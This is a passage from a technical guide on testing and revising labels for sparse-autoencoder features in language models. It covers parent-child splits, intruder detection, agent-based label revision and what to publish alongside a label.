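The researcher also needs many prompts, because removing a latent can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in different contexts and measured how the model's predictions changed. Few latents had one consistent effect. Those tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than those involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt. An average effect near zero could therefore hide strong effects that differ between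 prompts.

Removing a latent answers a different question from amplifying it. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the model acted linearly, the similarity between the effects of removing two latents would be

$$s_{\text{removal}} = \rho \cdot \cos\theta$$

where $\rho$ is the similarity of their activity and $\theta$ is the angle between the output changes that their directions cause. In their model of splitting, every child has the parent's direction, so $\cos\theta$ is 1 and only the similarity of activity matters. For the appeals latent and its parent, that is the 0.45 from the earlier example, and for two siblings it is 0, because they are never active together. Yet amplifying any of these latents by the same amount would change the output in exactly the same way. A difference in removal effects may therefore reflect only when the latents are active, which the input tests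 already measure.

### When the input and output differences disagree

Labels written from activating examples often describe a feature's effects poorly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a judge model a label and three sets of texts, one generated with the labelled feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. For Gemma 2 residual-stream autoencoders, the judge picked the right set about 49% of the time using labels from activating examples, compared with 33% by guessing. It picked correctly 55% to 57% of the time using output-centric labels, which a model writes from the words the feature makes more likely. Combining both kinds of information raised accuracy to about 66%.

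Broad labels pass this test too easily when the other sets come from amplifying random features, as they do in detection scoring when the negatives are random. To test a differential label, the other sets should come from amplifying the parent and a sibling.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of the features, had no clear relation for 13%, and described different aspects of the feature for 23%. For the remaining 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description. This last group matters most for child labels, because such a child could be active only on text about appeals but make the model write about the law in general, just as its parent does.

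Liu and colleagues found even less agreement. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both input and output, the two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% and different but related meanings for 63.7%. One feature in the latter group responds to tourism and makes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely. Both studies relied on people or models to sort the descriptions, so the exact shares depend on where they set the boundaries between categories.

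A mismatch of this kind doesn't make a differential label wrong, but it limits what the label covers. If the appeals latent passes the paired test and has the same effect on output as its parent, the clause is still a correct account of when the latent is active. Someone who amplified it to make a model write about appeals would be disappointed, however. The label should state the two parts separately:

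> Active on: legal proceedings in which a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision.
>
> Makes more likely: words about legal proceedings in general.

Siblings may also share an effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some split features that rank low by activity can still steer a model's output effectively. A researcher who wants to change the output may therefore do better by steering several siblings than by steering only the one whose label fits best.

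Conversely, a child can differ clearly from its parent in output but not in input. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes words about reputation more likely, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. In their data, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. If a child like this fails every input test, its distinguishing clause can describe the output instead, as in "makes words about reputation more likely", as long as amplifying the parent at the same strength doesn't have the same effect.

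## Revising a failed label, or concluding that no difference can be stated

A differential label can fail a test because its wording is wrong, the researcher chose the wrong parent, the scorer misread the label, or the latent is unreliable. Rewriting the clause helps only in the first case. The researcher can't identify the cause from the score alone and has to read the texts used to compute it.

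### Reading the mistakes

With the appeals label, the scorer wrongly accepted 10 of the 50 parent-only texts. Suppose a losing party says it may appeal in five of those 10, someone asks the same judge to reconsider in three, and the other two describe real appeals on which the latent was inactive.

Read loosely, "a party asks a higher court to review" covers the five possible appeals, so the researcher can change "asks" to "has asked" to exclude them. The three requests to the same judge don't fit the label, so the scorer misread it, and a second scorer might not make the same mistake. The latent is inactive on the two real appeals, and no accurate clause about appeals would exclude them. If the new wording corrected the five errors on possible appeals and changed nothing else, the within-parent score would rise from 0.85 to 0.90.

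Other failures look different in the tests:

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer accepts most of the child's texts and many of a sibling's | The clause is too broad | Add the sibling's texts to the prompt |
| The scorer rejects the child's weaker examples, but texts written from the label activate the child | The clause is too narrow | Add the rejected examples to the prompt |
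| The rejected examples have a pattern of their own | The child responds to several things | Write a clause for each pattern |
| A cutoff on the parent's activation predicts when the child is active | The two differ in strength | Compare the parent's strong and weak texts |
| Moving or replacing one word switches the child off, though the meaning stays the same | The child depends on a position or a token | Name the position or token |
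| The parent's label doesn't fit the child's marked tokens | The parent is wrong | Look for another parent |

A label can be so broad that texts written from it never activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer with feedback from features' activity, gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. Neuronpedia's label described web development instructions, and texts written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer narrowed the label to the Dart programming language, and texts written from the new label activated the feature strongly. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the problem was the feature rather than the label.

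In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) compare several scores to find out what is wrong with a label. One is clarity, which Boggust and colleagues also measured with texts written from the label. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts that fit the label activate the feature more than texts that don't. Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations occur only on texts that fit the label.

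One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Its clarity was low, but its responsiveness and purity were high, probably because the sampled texts contained few other belts. With parent-only texts about clothing, those two scores would probably have fallen too. Another feature's label described its main meaning correctly, but its purity was low because the feature also responded to unrelated things.

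Differences in strength and position need separate checks. If the child differs from its parent only in strength and the strong texts have nothing visible in common, the cutoff is still worth recording. To check for a difference in position, the researcher can put the same sentence at the start and in the middle of a longer text. Chen notes that the first token in a language model often has unusually large activations, which complicates this test. An autoencoder trained with a start marker but run without it can therefore respond to the first real word as if it were that marker.

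### Finding the text that doesn't belong

A failed label doesn't settle whether the child's texts differ from the parent's in any visible way. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes intruder detection, a test that checks for visible patterns without using a label. A judge reads five short texts, four that activate the latent at a similar strength and one intruder that activates other latents but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

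Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although most latents were easier for the people. Detection scores correlated less strongly with the task scores, at 0.59 for the model judge and 0.50 for people. Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that a latent is understandable only if someone can sum up its meaning in a few words.

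Their intruders can come from any other latent, so many will be about a different subject. To test a child, the researcher can draw the intruder from parent-only texts or a sibling's texts instead. This is a proposed adaptation, which Paulo and Belrose did not test. For the appeals latent, the judge might see four appeals and a plea bargain. Comparing the result with the label's score helps locate the fault:

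| Judge without a label | Scorer with the label | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The label states a visible difference |
| Succeeds | Fails | The label is at fault |
| Fails | Fails | There may be no visible difference |
| Fails | Succeeds | The difference is hard to see in five texts, or the label passed by luck |

The base64 latent for encoded ASCII text could produce the last result, because its pattern is visible only after someone decodes the strings.

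In 50 trials, someone guessing would find 10 intruders on average and 16 or more only about 3% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable minimum for success. If the researcher has only 50 child texts for these trials, each will appear four times, so the trials won't be fully independent and the 3% will be approximate.

A judge can also fail because the child mixes several patterns. Suppose 60% of the child's texts are about appeals and 40% are about requests for a pardon. Four texts drawn at random would all share a pattern in only about 16% of trials, and the intruder would be harder to spot in the rest. Before concluding that there is no difference, the researcher should group the child's texts by topic or wording and run the test within each group.

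The marks can also reveal which text is the intruder. In the stored fuzzing tests that Chen examined, a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969. Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in the intruder, but for a parent-only text it makes more sense to mark the tokens on which the parent is active. These marks should be similar in number and position to those in the child's texts. Chen also proves that if the marks follow the same distribution in both groups, no rule based on them alone can do better than guessing.

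*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, copies the pattern of marks from the latent's own examples onto the intruder. With text, this could put marks on irrelevant words, so intruders whose real marks already match that pattern are better. The researcher also has to check the child's activity on the whole intruder. In the same study, the latent under test was active somewhere in 5.8% of the intruders, and one latent was active in the intruder in 22 of its 24 trials.

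Another version of Paulo and Belrose's test suits latents that may differ only in how strongly they activate. All five texts activate the same latent, but the intruder activates it at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four texts came from the strongest. When the other four were weak, the model essentially never did better than guessing. A researcher comparing a parent's strong and weak texts should therefore use mostly strong ones.

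A difference can be easy to state even if it seems arbitrary. In *DECODE*, an expert compared a feature active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with one active only on "state". The expert classed the pair as incoherent splitting because the boundary wasn't conceptual. But "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" and "the word 'state'" are both good labels and would probably pass every input test, so there is no reason to record the pair as having no stated difference.

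The three experts in that study each assigned between 18 and 57 of 16,384 features to this category. That is weak evidence that such splits are rare, because each expert checked only 59 to 79 pairs by hand and used a classifier for the rest. By default, the system also skipped features that had no neighbour with a decoder similarity above 0.40, although a parent and child in the same autoencoder can be much less similar than that.

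One of the experts read a summary of the existing labels before the texts and later had to reverse three judgments. The two who read the texts first did not have this problem. Someone reviewing a failed label should likewise read the texts before the label.

### Systems that revise labels automatically

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma and colleagues combine their close negatives and component-based labels with a tree-based revision method. They report that both the components and the tree improved the labels. Components could be useful for a child feature with several patterns, because a researcher could correct the clause for one pattern without changing the others.

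Other systems use agents, which are language models that can run experiments. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes several explanations for a feature, writes a test text for each and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines each explanation, or tries another text if the result contradicts the explanation. One feature labelled "negative contractions using 'n't'" was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so the agent narrowed the label to "can't".

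Han and colleagues tested ten features in each of four layers of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share of generated sentences that strongly activated the feature rose from 0.30 with one-shot labels to 0.59 with the agent's. The correlation between predicted and real activity on held-out texts rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. One would expect this from a system that revises labels by writing texts, since a narrow label can do well on generated sentences and still miss many natural ones.

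Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe InterpAgent, which keeps rival explanations of a feature and writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 matched controls. It ranks the explanations on seven measures and uses the weakest scores to decide what to revise. Poor detection, for example, suggests that an explanation is too broad. If two explanations with different meanings have similar support, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as responding to several things.

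For each feature, the original one-shot label competed with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, the original would come first 20% of the time.

| Model that wrote the labels | Features | Original label ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% |

The results for Gemini and Claude are close to what five equally good labels would produce, and with GPT-4o mini the original label did better than that. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando still present these results as a consistent improvement, because some revision came first for most features. The individual cases are more convincing. For example, one feature's original label described technology and troubleshooting but missed the obvious fact that the text was in informal French, which the revisions added.

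The process took 13 model calls per feature and cost $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, compared with $0.0002 for a one-shot label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain in a similar experiment, which they described on the forum LessWrong. They first checked EleutherAI's one-shot labels for 50 features of Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the output, two were wrong and three were unclear. They then built an agent that could write contrasting texts, try to disprove its own explanation and amplify the feature.

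The agent's labels for 27 features averaged 81.6% across three automated scores, compared with 83.8% for the one-shot labels and 67.6% for labels by human experts, who could also test prompts and amplify features. For one feature, the label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while a more careful human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer had trouble applying detailed labels, and that some features may have no clean one-sentence description. Both explanations matter for differential labels, because a distinguishing clause adds detail. If a clause fails, a shorter wording and a second scorer are worth trying before rejecting the difference it describes.

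None of these experiments measured gains on parent-only texts, so they don't show whether revision improves a distinguishing clause. An agent might do better if its score rewarded such a clause. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rarely used its tool for amplifying features, because the results didn't raise its score.

### Why revision needs fresh texts

A researcher who keeps revising a label against the same texts will eventually fit the quirks of those texts. In one of Parkhamchuk and Payne's runs, the agent tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times, seeking a 2% improvement. As with the choice among ten labels, chance would inflate the best score among 45 equally good wordings. The inflation would be about 0.02 if the scores varied independently with a standard deviation of just 0.01. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both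 the agent and the one-shot method, but its advantage may partly reflect the same effect.

More rounds can also make a label worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw several runs in which the agent found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a poorer one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that most of the improvement comes in the first one or two rounds. But with Claude, the fourth revision ranked best for 23.3% of features and the first revision for 16.7%, so their data show no clear place to stop. It is sensible to set a limit in advance, such as three rounds, and keep every version.

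The researcher also needs to divide the texts before revising the label. The appeals latent has 100 child texts for scoring. The researcher can use 50 of them, with 50 parent-only texts, to find mistakes and choose between versions. The other 50 and their own parent-only texts stay unread until the wording is final, and the researcher then scores the chosen label on them once. All passages from one document belong in the same set.

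If the label fails the final test and the researcher revises it again, the texts from that test become revision texts, and the next final test needs new ones. At the invented rates, 64 million tokens gave 140 usable child texts, so another 50 would take about 23 million tokens. Generated pairs are easier to produce but can't replace natural texts, because a writer working from the old label may repeat its omissions.

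### When to publish a label, and what to publish with it

The following rule combines the tests. It is a proposal, and the researcher should fix its thresholds before looking at the final texts.

1. **Check the parent.** If its label doesn't fit the child's marked tokens, correct the label or choose another parent before going further.
2. **Publish the differential label** if it reaches a pass mark set with the placebo split, beats the parent's label by at least two standard errors, and predicts the child's activity on new paired texts. It should also beat the stand-alone label, or there is little reason to replace it.
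3. **Keep only the parent's label** if the differential label fails but the judge can find the intruder, or if there are too few texts to decide. Mark the difference as unresolved, because a better explainer may be able to state it.
4. **Record "no stated difference"** if the label still fails after the planned revisions, the judge does no better than guessing, and amplifying the child has no distinct effect on the output. The parent's label still describes what the two latents share.

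Suppose the revised appeals label leads the scorer to accept 44 of the 50 final child texts and 6 of the 50 parent-only texts. Its entry might look like this, with invented results:

```
Label:          Legal proceedings in which a party has asked a
                higher court to review a lower court's decision
Parent:         Legal proceedings (from a smaller autoencoder)
Final texts:    50 child, 50 parent-only, not used in revision
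Within-parent:  0.88 (standard error 0.03)
Parent's label: 0.50    Gain: 0.38
Stand-alone:    0.58
Second scorer:  0.86
Paired texts:   child active as predicted in 16 of 20 pairs
Intruders:      37 of 50 found, all from parent-only texts
Revisions:      1 of 3 allowed
```

The entry should also identify both autoencoders and their layers, the activation cutoffs, and the exact models and prompts used as explainer and scorer. It should include the contrast texts, including each sibling's set and the near misses from outside the parent. Another researcher can then test a new label on the same texts or check whether the comparison left out a sibling.

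Publishing the marked tokens is also important. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests include the texts and the scorer's answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the pipeline's code. The middle-token rule's score of 0.979 depends on that reconstruction, and would fall to 0.880 if the marks in the negatives were placed at random. Chen recommends reporting the label's score alongside the best score that any such rule gets without the label.

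An entry that states no difference should give the number of trials, the judge, and every clause that failed, because the conclusion depends on how hard the researcher looked. If the judge found 11 of 50 intruders, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 13% to 35%, so a weak but visible difference is still possible. A researcher with a stronger model or more texts can then start from the failed clauses.
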